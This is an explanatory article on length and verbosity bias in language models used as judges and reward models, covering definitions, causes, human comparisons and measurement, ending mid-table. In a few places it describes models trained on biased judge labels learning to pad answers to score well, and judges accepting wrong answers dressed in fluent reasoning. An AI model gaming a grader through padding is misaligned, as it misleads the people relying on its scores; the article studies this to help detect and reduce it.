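# Length and verbosity bias in language models used as judges and annotators

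## What judge models do and what length bias means

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes a new answer to each question, and most questions have no answer key. Two good explanations of the same fact may hardly share a sentence. Human readers can grade such text, but they are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the grading to a second language model, called the judge, which reads one or more answers and returns a score or a choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularise the practice. Excluding ties, its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

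A judge model's decision can depend on how long an answer is, even when the extra words add nothing. A precise definition of this bias is easier to give after describing what a judge receives and which part of its output people keep.

### From prompt to verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole operation as one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to evaluate, C is the context around it (usually a prompt template), ⊕ combines the two, P is the probability distribution that the language model defines over possible continuations, and E is the resulting evaluation. The judge evaluates only by continuing a text, one word fragment at a time, and some part of the continuation counts as its decision. Anything in the text before that point can affect the decision, including an answer's length.

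A verdict is the judge's decision on one item, given as A, B or tie, or as a number. A verdict stored as data for evaluation or training is a label, and a judge that produces labels is also an annotator.

An invented example will make the formats concrete. The question is why ice floats on water. The short answer has 40 words, and it is correct:

Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, its molecules lock into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more room.

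The padded answer has 120 words and contains the same facts:

> That is a good question, and the answer comes down to density. Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. In other words, liquid water is the denser of the two, and ice is the less dense one. When water freezes, its molecules lock into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more room. To put it another way, the same molecules fill a larger space once they have frozen than they did before. This means that a block of ice weighs less than an equal volume of water. So, to sum up, ice is less dense than liquid water because of the way its molecules sit together when it freezes, and that is why it floats.

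In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains the question, both answers and some instructions. The default template of Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge must write a short explanation and then give its verdict in double square brackets as A, B, or C for a tie. A script then extracts that letter. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, some pipelines call the judge twice with the answers in swapped positions and record a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

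In single-answer scoring, the judge sees the question and one answer, and returns a rating, for instance from 1 to 10. This scales better than pairwise comparison because ten models need ten sets of scores but make 45 pairs. However, according to Zheng and colleagues, single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, that pairwise grading is of little use where no second answer exists or where users need a finer scale than better or worse.

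A judge can also score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written beforehand, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations. Under the HealthBench grader prompt, reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the judge sees one criterion at a time and returns an explanation and a true-or-false field. It has to decide whether the answer meets that criterion rather than whether the answer is good. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The final score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points and clipped to between 0 and 1 (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

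Suppose a rubric for the ice question gives 5 points for naming density, 4 for the open lattice and −2 for needless repetition. The short answer gets 9/9, or 1, and the padded answer gets 7/9, about 0.78. Without the repetition criterion, both would get 1. If the judge applies each criterion as written, padding can earn few points under this kind of rubric, but it loses points only if the rubric includes a criterion that penalises it.

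*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied this grading at scale, using HealthBench's grader prompt on 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, with a separate request to the judge for each of 41,180 criteria. But when Dev and colleagues tested five methods on four expert-graded benchmarks, splitting a rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler approaches, and a single rubric was the most accurate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that the output of graders built on language models, whatever the format, varies between runs and that these graders need calibration against human graders.

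### Three uses in which length matters

Most published work on length concerns ranking models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge returns the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. (A label that stores such a probability, say 0.6 for answer A, is a soft label.) *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers, varying only one line of the prompt. The model's win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. A 41-point swing from one line of prompting makes it hard to tell from the leaderboard which model is better.

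Verdicts also serve as training data. A developer collects pairs of answers, records which one the judge preferred, and trains a reward model on these preference labels. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, and it is trained to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. Another model is then trained to write answers that score well. In some pipelines the judge supplies the reward itself, a use *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also mentions. A length effect in the judge's verdicts can reach the trained model. If the labels favour the padded ice answer, the reward model can learn to score padding higher, and the next chatbot can learn to pad.

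*RM-Bench* (2024) provides some indirect evidence on this. Its tests included pairs in which the better answer was concise and the worse one verbose. Models trained with the reward models that did well on these pairs tended to gain more once AlpacaEval's scores took length into account. This is a correlation, so other differences between the reward models may explain part of it.

Other users want labels on the text itself, such as grades for student essays or quality marks for dialogues. Length bias in these labels harms people who write briefly, even when nobody is ranking models. For dialogues, length can mean the length of the whole conversation or of individual utterances. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, compare generated job interviews under an instruction to disregard conversation length. Longer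 interviews ranked slightly lower, while interviews with longer individual utterances ranked higher, and the second effect was stronger. The paper takes the first result as a sign that the instruction works, but this seems premature because verdicts given under the instruction cannot by themselves show what the judges would have done without it. The judges may also have ranked interviews with longer utterances higher simply because those utterances contained more content.

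### Length bias and verbosity bias

A judge has length bias if an answer's length affects its verdict even when quality stays the same. The bias can favour longer or shorter answers, and *BiasScope* (2026) also defines it in both directions. Verbosity bias is the form in which a judge rates an answer higher because of padding that adds no information. A judge has this bias if it reliably prefers the padded answer to the short one in the ice example and in pairs like it. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives an example from network operations, where a judge with this bias might rate a long, vague troubleshooting guide above the one short command that fixes the fault.

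Definitions vary a little. Zheng and colleagues use "verbosity bias" for any preference for longer answers that are less clear, less accurate or of lower quality than shorter ones, which includes preferring a long wrong answer to a short right one. *AudioJudge* (2025) describes a preference for longer responses "when content is otherwise equal", which is closer to the sense used here.

The direction of length bias differs between judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models 50 pairs, each made of an answer and a longer version meant to add no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B preferred the longer version more often, by a margin equal to 22 of the 50 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version more often, by a margin equal to 6 pairs. That second margin is small, and a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the padding. Still, the judges differed enough that nobody should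 assume the direction of an untested judge's bias.

A judge that prefers longer answers does not necessarily have either bias, because longer answers are often better. A third ice answer, also of 120 words, could explain the hydrogen bonds that hold the lattice open and add that water is densest at about 4 °C. A judge that picks it over the short answer may be judging correctly, and the template described above, which mentions "depth" and "level of detail", encourages that choice. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer, so it measures a preference for informativeness separately from a preference for length.

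It follows that a correlation between length and score settles little. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' ratings rise with answer length, overall and on each dimension of quality it examined. A biased judge would produce that pattern, and so would a fair judge whose longer answers happened to be the better ones. The AlpacaEval swing has the same ambiguity, because a request for as much detail as possible can bring in more facts as well as more words. (It remains a problem for the leaderboard either way, if the aim is to compare models and not their prompts.)

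A judge model can agree closely with human raters and still have a length bias, because the raters may have the same bias. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's developers originally did not control for length because humans had shown similar biases in the data the developers analysed.

What one needs to ask is counterfactual: would the verdict change if only the length changed? Ye and colleagues put this in a form that one can run. Let I be the instructions, Q the question and R₁ and R₂ two answers, and let g be an edit that lengthens an answer while preserving its correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning. Then compare

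y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂) with ŷ = LLM(I, Q, R₁, g(R₂)).

For the ice question, R₂ is the short answer, g(R₂) is the padded one, and R₁ is an answer from another model. If R₁ beats the short answer but loses to the padded one, the 80 added words have turned a loss into a win. One such reversal could be chance, since a judge may give different verdicts on the same input, so the evidence has to come from many pairs.

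Nobody can change an answer's length and nothing else. The padded answer also repeats itself and opens with a pleasantry, which are small defects. If a judge prefers the padded answer, that is hard to explain except as bias, because nothing in the added words deserves credit. A preference for the unpadded answer is weaker evidence of a bias towards short answers, because the judge may just be marking down repetition as a careful reader would. That could explain Soumik's result for Claude Sonnet 4, especially as the same model almost always preferred a complete answer to one cut short.

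In related work on whole models, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the judge would prefer if the evaluated model's answers were the same length as the baseline's. They do this statistically from existing verdicts, without editing any answers.

### The rationale and the judge's own reasoning

A rationale is free text in which a judge model or human annotator gives reasons for a verdict. Many judge prompts ask for one along with the verdict. Whether the rationale comes before or after the verdict matters because a language model generates text in sequence, and each token depends on the text before it.

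In a reasoning-first output, the judge writes its rationale before its verdict, so the verdict depends on the rationale. Both the default template of Zheng and colleagues and HealthBench's grader prompt use this order. In a verdict-first output, the judge gives its reasons after the verdict, so the written reasons cannot change it, but the request for them might, because it is already in the prompt. With a separate-call rationale, the pipeline stores the verdict and then asks for reasons in a new call, so the request cannot affect the verdict either. A judge can also give a verdict without a rationale. Gu and colleagues reprint a pairwise template in which the judge need not explain its choice.

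A judge model's rationale can describe padding as a merit. Zheng and colleagues took an answer about molecular biology that contained a two-item list and added reworded copies of both items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, two models used as judges in 2023, preferred the longer version, and their rationales praised it as more detailed. GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy and chose the original.

Length bias concerns the length of the answer being judged, not the length of the judge's rationale or other reasoning. A judge may write 300 words about the 40-word ice answer or a single letter about the padded one. The two lengths are easy to confuse when the answer is itself a chain of reasoning. For example, *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs a bare correct result with a long, persuasive but wrong derivation. That derivation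 is part of the answer, so a judge biased toward length would tend to favor it however briefly the judge itself reasoned.

Long material may also make a judge less accurate without making it favour longer answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the items of several datasets into four groups by length and measured the judges' accuracy in each. How accuracy changed with length depended on the dataset, and it did not always fall. Where it does fall, the errors could favour the longer answer, the shorter one or neither, so a drop in accuracy on long texts does not measure length bias.

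## Why judges often favour longer answers

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why judges often favour longer answers. Longer answers usually contain more information, and judges give credit for it. Judge models also learn from preference data, and if longer answers won more often in that data, the models may have learned to prefer length itself. Finally, a long answer can look like careful work, and a judge may take that as evidence that the answer is right.

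All three can operate in the same judge, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. It matters which one dominates, because a judge that rewards information is following the instructions in most judge prompts, while one that rewards length itself will reward the padded ice answer as readily as the one about hydrogen bonds.

### More information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, start from the observation that length is only a surface feature, so a judge may really be responding to something that usually comes with it. They write Q_e(z|x) for the quality that judge e sees in an answer z to an instruction x, and they assume that

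Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

D is the answer's desirability, defined as the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length. H is the information mass, the amount of information in the answer, and it generally grows with length. H is measured with conditional entropy, which expresses how unpredictable one thing remains once you know another. Repeated text is easy to predict, so repetition should add almost nothing to H. On this account, a model wins a comparison when its answer has a higher Q than the baseline's.

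In the ice question, the padded answer has about the same information mass as the short one, and the answer about hydrogen bonds has more. A judge that works as the formula describes would therefore prefer the hydrogen-bond answer to the short one, but would have no reason to prefer the padded answer.

To test the two terms, Hu and colleagues used the AlpacaEval instructions and had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 generate the answers, serve as the baseline and judge the results. Unmodified answers therefore have a win rate of 50%. In one experiment, they kept the entropy roughly constant and changed the desirability. The win rate fell below 50% when they tripled the length of each answer by pasting it three times in a row. It also fell below 50% when they asked for lengthy answers full of broad, unrelated details, or for answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical or toxic. Asking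 for sound reasoning raised the win rate.

The other experiment varied the amount of information in the answers, using prompts that did not mention desirability. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed answers won 65.8%. The detailed answers also had higher measured entropy. When the prompt asked for answers to be relevant and logical as well as detailed, they won 70.2%.

The result for the tripled answers is the most useful one here. A judge that simply rewarded length would have chosen them, so the result rules out that explanation of length bias, at least for this judge. It is weaker evidence about subtle padding, because any reader notices an answer pasted three times, while the padded ice answer rewords its facts. Reworded list items were enough to fool two of the three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested.

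The experiments show that desirability and information both affect the verdict, but not that the two add up as in the formula. It is not obvious how to add them, since one is a probability and the other an entropy. Asking for detail may also make an answer clearer or better organised, as well as more informative.

A larger problem is that entropy does not measure usefulness. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers to the question of whether a tweet is offensive. It preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words to a much shorter one that human readers preferred. They attribute this to the excess length, which they say raised the information mass. If redundant text can raise information mass, then the term covers some padding as well as information, and a judge that prefers more of it will not always prefer the better answer. GPT-4 and the humans agreed when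 the competing answer was of similar length, and comparing answers of similar length is the idea behind the AdapAlpaca benchmark that Hu and colleagues propose.

Judges reward added content, and this probably explains much of the raw correlation between length and win rate. It does not explain why a judge would choose an answer with additions that no reader wants. Hu and colleagues also found that ten commonly used reward models scored detailed answers higher than concise ones. Since reward models learn to score answers from labelled pairs, the labels are an obvious place to look for the rest of the explanation.

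### Preferences learned from data

A reward model usually learns under the assumption that the probability of preferring answer R₁ to answer R₂ is

P(R₁ ≻ R₂) = σ(W(R₁) − W(R₂))

where W is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the training pairs. A model can then fit the labels better than chance by adding a little to the score for each extra word, without learning anything else about the answers. It makes no difference whether the annotators liked the words or the content, because the label records only which answer won. Chat models that serve as judges have often gone through training on such preferences too, so they could pick up the same habit.

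*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of inheritance in five features of model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The study used counterfactual pairs, which are answers that differ mainly in one feature. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The study compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Each feature had 100 questions, and three people judged each pair. The study tested four reward models and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

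Across all five features, the models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. On average, the features had a weak negative correlation with the human labels (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with the labels of a strong reward model (+0.36).

These averages are not a good measure of length bias in particular. For length alone, the models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases, compared with 89.5% for list formatting. With only 100 questions, the sampling error on a figure like 60.1% could be as much as five points, so the preference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The answers in each pair also differ in more than length. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The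 longer one is tedious to read, but it adds information that some readers would want, namely that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that cortisol is the hormone involved in stress.

To connect these preferences with training data, they examined 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A model could learn to favour lists and jargon from imbalances like these. But the paper doesn't single out a comparable figure for length, so it links length bias to this data mostly by analogy with the other features.

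A fine-tuning experiment gives the theory some further support. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. The preference for the exaggerated version shrank for all five features, although for length the disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points. So labels can change how a reward model treats these features, but this does not prove that the original labels caused the preferences, since retraining can also reduce a preference that had another cause. Nobody outside the companies can run the same check on the three prompted judges, because their preference data is not public.

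### Text that looks like work

A judge that cannot tell whether an answer is right may rely on indirect signs, such as a long, orderly derivation. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by showing judges the same final answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. A model answered 500 questions from each of several datasets, writing out its reasoning before a short final answer. Judges labelled each answer "certain" if they were sure it was correct and "uncertain" if not. The pass rate is the share of answers that a judge accepted, and agreement is the share of verdicts that matched the truth.

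In a test on Natural Questions, a dataset of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which was right only 35.6% of the time. Showing the judge the reasoning behind the answers raised the share it accepted from 63.8% to 93.6% and lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 41.2%. Accuracy fell because the judge accepted about 91% of the wrong answers, up from about 57% without the reasoning. It also accepted nearly all the right answers, up from about three quarters, but there were too few of those to make up the difference.

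In one of the examples, the question was who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The answering model first placed the song on the wrong album, then wrote a coherent account of a fan who took part in the video and arrived at the wrong name. Each step follows fairly plausibly from the one before, so a judge without the correct answer has little basis for objecting.

Stronger judges did not always react this way. The table shows how results on the same dataset changed when judges saw the answer with its reasoning instead of the answer alone.

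| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Answers that were correct | Pass rate | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 63.8% → 93.6% | 54.6% → 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |

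When a weak model wrote the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to find mistakes and became stricter and more accurate. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, the same judge accepted many more wrong answers, and GPT-4o did even worse. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it ends in a wrong answer. If so, a judge's reliability depends on how capable it is relative to the writer, and even a strong judge can be misled when it grades strong models.

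When a judge is tested on easy questions, where nearly all the answers are correct, the same effect can look like an improvement. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, about 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When Qwen3-8B judged those answers with the reasoning shown, it passed 99.0% of them, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, mostly because it passed more answers. On a set of harder mathematics problems chosen so that half the answers were wrong, showing the reasoning also raised its pass rate, from 70.7% to 92.1%, but its agreement with the truth fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

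These results measure length bias only indirectly, because the reasoning also carries information about whether the answer is right. In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. Almost every judge then accepted fewer answers. With the sentences at the start of the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, slightly below the 63.0% it had shown with no reasoning at all. With them at the end, it fell only to 86.0%. This suggests that fluent, connected text persuades the judge, rather than the number of words, and that length matters because a long answer has more room for such text. Hu and colleagues likewise found low win rates for answers full of unrelated details.

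The judges in this experiment had to answer without reasoning first, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. A newer judge that reasons before giving a verdict might be less biased toward longer answers.

### When longer text scores lower

If judges learn to associate length with quality from their training data, then data with the opposite pattern should produce the opposite bias. Machine translation provides a good test. Its quality estimation metrics are models that score a translation against the source text, without a reference translation. The human scores they learn from usually subtract points for each error, so a longer passage has more chances to lose points.

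*Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four such metrics on translations from English into ten languages. Two, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, were models trained for the purpose, and the other two used Gemini 2.5 as a prompted judge. Each metric scored the first segment of a professionally corrected translation, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. The study treated these translations as free of errors, so the score should have stayed about the same, but all four metrics gave lower scores as the text grew. On a 100-point scale, the drop from one segment to five was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24, depending on the language, and 1.8 to 8.5 points for Gemini with a direct judging prompt.

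On that scale a minor error costs 4 points, so the largest drop amounts to about two minor errors in a passage of five to ten sentences. Zhang and colleagues consider this far more than real imperfections could explain. That may be too confident, because a strict reader could well find two small faults in that much professionally translated text. Their other experiment avoids this problem by comparing translations of the same source. A language model produced several rewordings of each translation, and two bilingual reviewers confirmed that the shorter and longer versions were equally good. On average, the two trained metrics preferred the shorter version in 50.4% to 60.4% of cases, depending on the metric and on whether the translation was from or into English. Results for individual language pairs varied widely. CometKiwi preferred the shorter version in 75.7% of translations from Japanese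 into English, while MetricX-24 did so in only 44.0% of those from Chinese. The preference also tended to grow with the difference in length.

The link between length bias and training data is better established for MetricX-24 than in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that long translations without errors were rare in the metric's training data, so a model could learn to expect errors in any long text. Larger versions of the metric did not reliably show less bias, which suggests that a lack of capacity was not the problem. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the metric to predict errors relative to length instead of the raw error score, and its scores again agreed with the human ones. Only the training target had changed, so the skewed labels are very likely the main cause of the bias.

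The remaining results are for Gemini, a general model with no special training on these scores, and the task alone may explain them. A judge that has to look for errors in a translation can report a false one in any sentence, so longer translations get more false reports. If so, a judge that marks grammar mistakes in student essays might also treat long essays harshly, but favour them when asked about depth, a prediction that would be easy to test.

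The direction of length bias therefore seems to depend on the data and the task as well as the model. Soumik found that two judges leaned in opposite directions on the same expansion pairs, and because the task was also the same, the difference had to come from the models.

### Do people share the preference?

People also tend to choose longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments of answers by 30 models in ten Indian languages and had GPT-4 judge the same items. Both people and GPT-4 slightly preferred longer answers, and the preference was slightly stronger in people. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, and Watts and colleagues suspect this is because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish.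 They did not control for quality, and they noticed that people liked answers that explained things with examples. Examples make answers longer, so some of the preference for length was probably a preference for better explanations.

Human readers also judged the concise and detailed answers that Hu and colleagues had collected. They preferred the concise answers in 10.8% of comparisons and the detailed ones in 61.6%. GPT-4's figures were 16.0% and 65.8%, so the gap was about 50 points for both. Either people and GPT-4 were about equally biased towards the detailed answers, or both were right that those answers were better.

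Expert knowledge does not seem to remove the preference for longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. The preferred answers were systematically longer. The clinicians also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. For about 5,000 comparisons, the paper tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than a model without any features. A statistical model using the two safety ratings scored 0.551, while one using length and ratings of clarity and completeness scored 0.588. A model using all these features scored 0.731.

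These figures do not isolate length, because clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, or the combined fit would be much higher than 0.731. The clinicians rarely chose against their own safety ratings, preferring the answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. In 39.0%, however, they scored the preferred answer as no more accurate than the rejected one, so something else must have influenced their choice. Length may have contributed, but Elhassan and colleagues present their analysis as a search for possible mechanisms and do not claim to have shown a cause.

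Whether a shared preference for length counts as a bias depends partly on what the verdicts are for. A company that wants to predict which answer its users will choose needs a judge whose choices match theirs, including any preference for length. A hospital that wants to know which answer is safe has no such reason to keep that preference. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, longer answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as shorter ones (49.6% against 24.1%), although harder cases may have drawn longer answers. Agreeing with clinicians' preferences there would not make a judge a good guide to safety.

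People can have a length bias too, so a judge that agrees with human readers may still be biased. Most comparisons with people also use ordinary answers, in which length and content vary together, so they cannot isolate the effect of length. The counterfactual pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* come closer to a fair test. The prompted judges departed furthest from the human majority on the pairs that tested length and vagueness. People and judges may thus agree about most long answers and still disagree about those that someone has lengthened on purpose. Deliberately lengthened answers matter more to a developer who trains on a judge's labels, since a model in training will produce padding if the judge prefers it.

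## Measuring length bias in a given judge

A judge can agree with people and still have a length bias, so anyone who relies on one has to test it on pairs of answers in which the longer answer is not always the better one. Researchers have run such tests since 2023, and the early ones already show the main difficulties.

### Two early tests

Zheng and colleagues tried the reworded-list trick described earlier on 23 answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. They had GPT-4 reword the numbered list in each answer, then placed the new list before the original. A judge failed if it rated the lengthened answer better. The judges always returned a tie when shown two identical answers, so the failures did not come from an inability to return ties.

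According to the summary in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed on over 90% of the answers and GPT-4 on fewer than 10%. There were only 23 answers, so GPT-4 failed on at most two, and two failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The test also covers only one rather conspicuous kind of padding.

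Saito and colleagues had Vicuna-7b, a small open model, write 100 answers to each of three creative writing tasks, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same task in both orders, and the researchers recorded a draw unless the two verdicts agreed. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But the pattern differed between tasks, and for a post comparing smartphones, the verdicts varied widely when the two answers were similar in length.

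As Saito and colleagues point out, this does not establish a bias, because Vicuna's longer answers may have been better. Their second experiment therefore measured GPT-4 against human choices from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with preference labels. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer conversation, and much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. People in this dataset also leaned towards longer answers, so the experiment measures how far the judge departs from human preference, which may itself be biased. Saito and colleagues accept this because they are interested in judges that replace human annotators.

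### Running a test

The first step is to build the pairs. An expansion pair contains an answer and a longer version that adds words but no content, like the short and padded ice answers. A truncation pair contains a complete answer and a version cut short, so the longer one is better. The original answers should come from the pipeline that the judge will serve. The padding should lengthen them by about as much as answers in that pipeline differ in length, because a judge's preference can change with the size of the difference.

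A language model can write the padding, but its output needs checking. When Soumik had a model expand 50 answers, 16 came out shorter than the originals. Padding can also introduce a new fact or a mistake, which changes the quality of the answer. The two versions should also have the same formatting, because otherwise the test measures the judge's preferences for length and formatting together. Four of Soumik's five judges clearly preferred answers in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, to plain prose with the same content. Their preference scores ranged from +0.40 to +0.76, where 0 means no preference.

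The order of the two answers should be randomized or, better, the judge should see every pair in both orders. This step is needed even if the judge looked neutral in someone else's test, because it may still favor one position in a different test. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the same model's choices on MT-Bench were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. Repeating the test in the same order would not have revealed this, since the model gave nearly the same verdicts each time.

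The judge should then run exactly as it does in the pipeline, with the same prompt, settings and model version, because even a request for step-by-step reasoning can change the result. Providers can also change the model behind a name such as "gpt-4o", so it helps to record the exact version when they disclose it. A few pairs of identical answers, as in Zheng and colleagues' test, will show whether the judge returns ties when it should.

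A verdict names a position, A or B, so the evaluator counts the words in both answers to see whether the judge chose the longer one. The verdict scores +1 if it did, −1 if it chose the shorter one and 0 for a tie. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the pair's score is the average of the two values. A judge that always picks the first answer then gets 0 on every pair.

In Soumik's data, the longer answer was in position A in 34 of the 50 pairs and in position B in the other 16. If a judge always chose the longer answer, someone who assumed that A was always longer would give the judge a score of (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36 instead of +1. An earlier version of Soumik's analysis confused position with length in this way, and the published version corrects it.

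But correct mapping does not fix an unbalanced order. A judge that always picked A, regardless of length, would also score +0.36 on these pairs. If Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position as strongly here as it did for Norman and colleagues, that alone would shift its score by about 0.09 (2 × 0.125 × 0.36). Showing each pair in both orders removes the problem.

The last step is to compute a measure of the bias and a confidence interval for it. For a judge that scores answers one at a time, the measure is the longer version's score minus the shorter version's, averaged over all pairs, with each version scored in a separate call.

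### Three measures

The simplest measure is the signed score on expansion pairs:

b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

The bias score b is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, prefers the shorter one in 15 and calls 5 ties, b is (30 − 15)/50 = +0.30. This measure comes closest to the counterfactual definition of length bias because the content stays roughly fixed. But b describes the judge's choices when the answers differ in little besides length, so it does not show how often extra length would outweigh a real difference in quality. Opposite preferences can also cancel out, for example if a judge prefers long explanations but short stories.

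The second measure, the accuracy gap, requires pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

LB = accuracy where the better answer is longer − accuracy where the better answer is shorter

Saito and colleagues proposed this measure, although they subtract error rates, which gives the same number. Using the human choices in HH-RLHF, they obtained +0.428 for GPT-3.5 and +0.328 for GPT-4. If a judge ignored quality, its LB would equal b, because it would be right whenever the answer of its preferred length happened to be better. LB and b can differ greatly for a judge that responds to quality.

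Errors in the labels carry over into LB. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in 300, and that annotators mislabel 10% of each group. They then choose the longer answer in 660 pairs, correctly in 630, and the shorter one in 340, correctly in 270. A perfect judge would agree with the labels in 95% of the pairs where annotators chose the longer answer and 79% of those where they chose the shorter one. Its LB would be +16 points, although it has no length bias. HH-RLHF has only one human verdict per comparison, so some of GPT-4's +0.328 may come from such errors.

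The gap also mixes the effect of length with the effect of information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports an LB of 32.9 points for GPT-4o on questions about images. GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on whether the better answer was the more informative one, with a gap of 59.0 points. Among pairs of similar length, this second gap was still 44.6 points. Much of the apparent response to length in such data may therefore be a response to how informative the answers are.

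Tests with objectively correct answers avoid the labelling problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on GSM8K's mathematics problems. It prompted a language model to make solutions at least two to three times longer while keeping the same answer. The table gives the accuracy of five reward models, before any correction, and the resulting LB.

| Reward model | Correct solution is verbose | Correct solution is concise | LB, in points |
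|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 49.5% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 75.2% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 79.3% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 84.9% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 81.2% | −25.0 |

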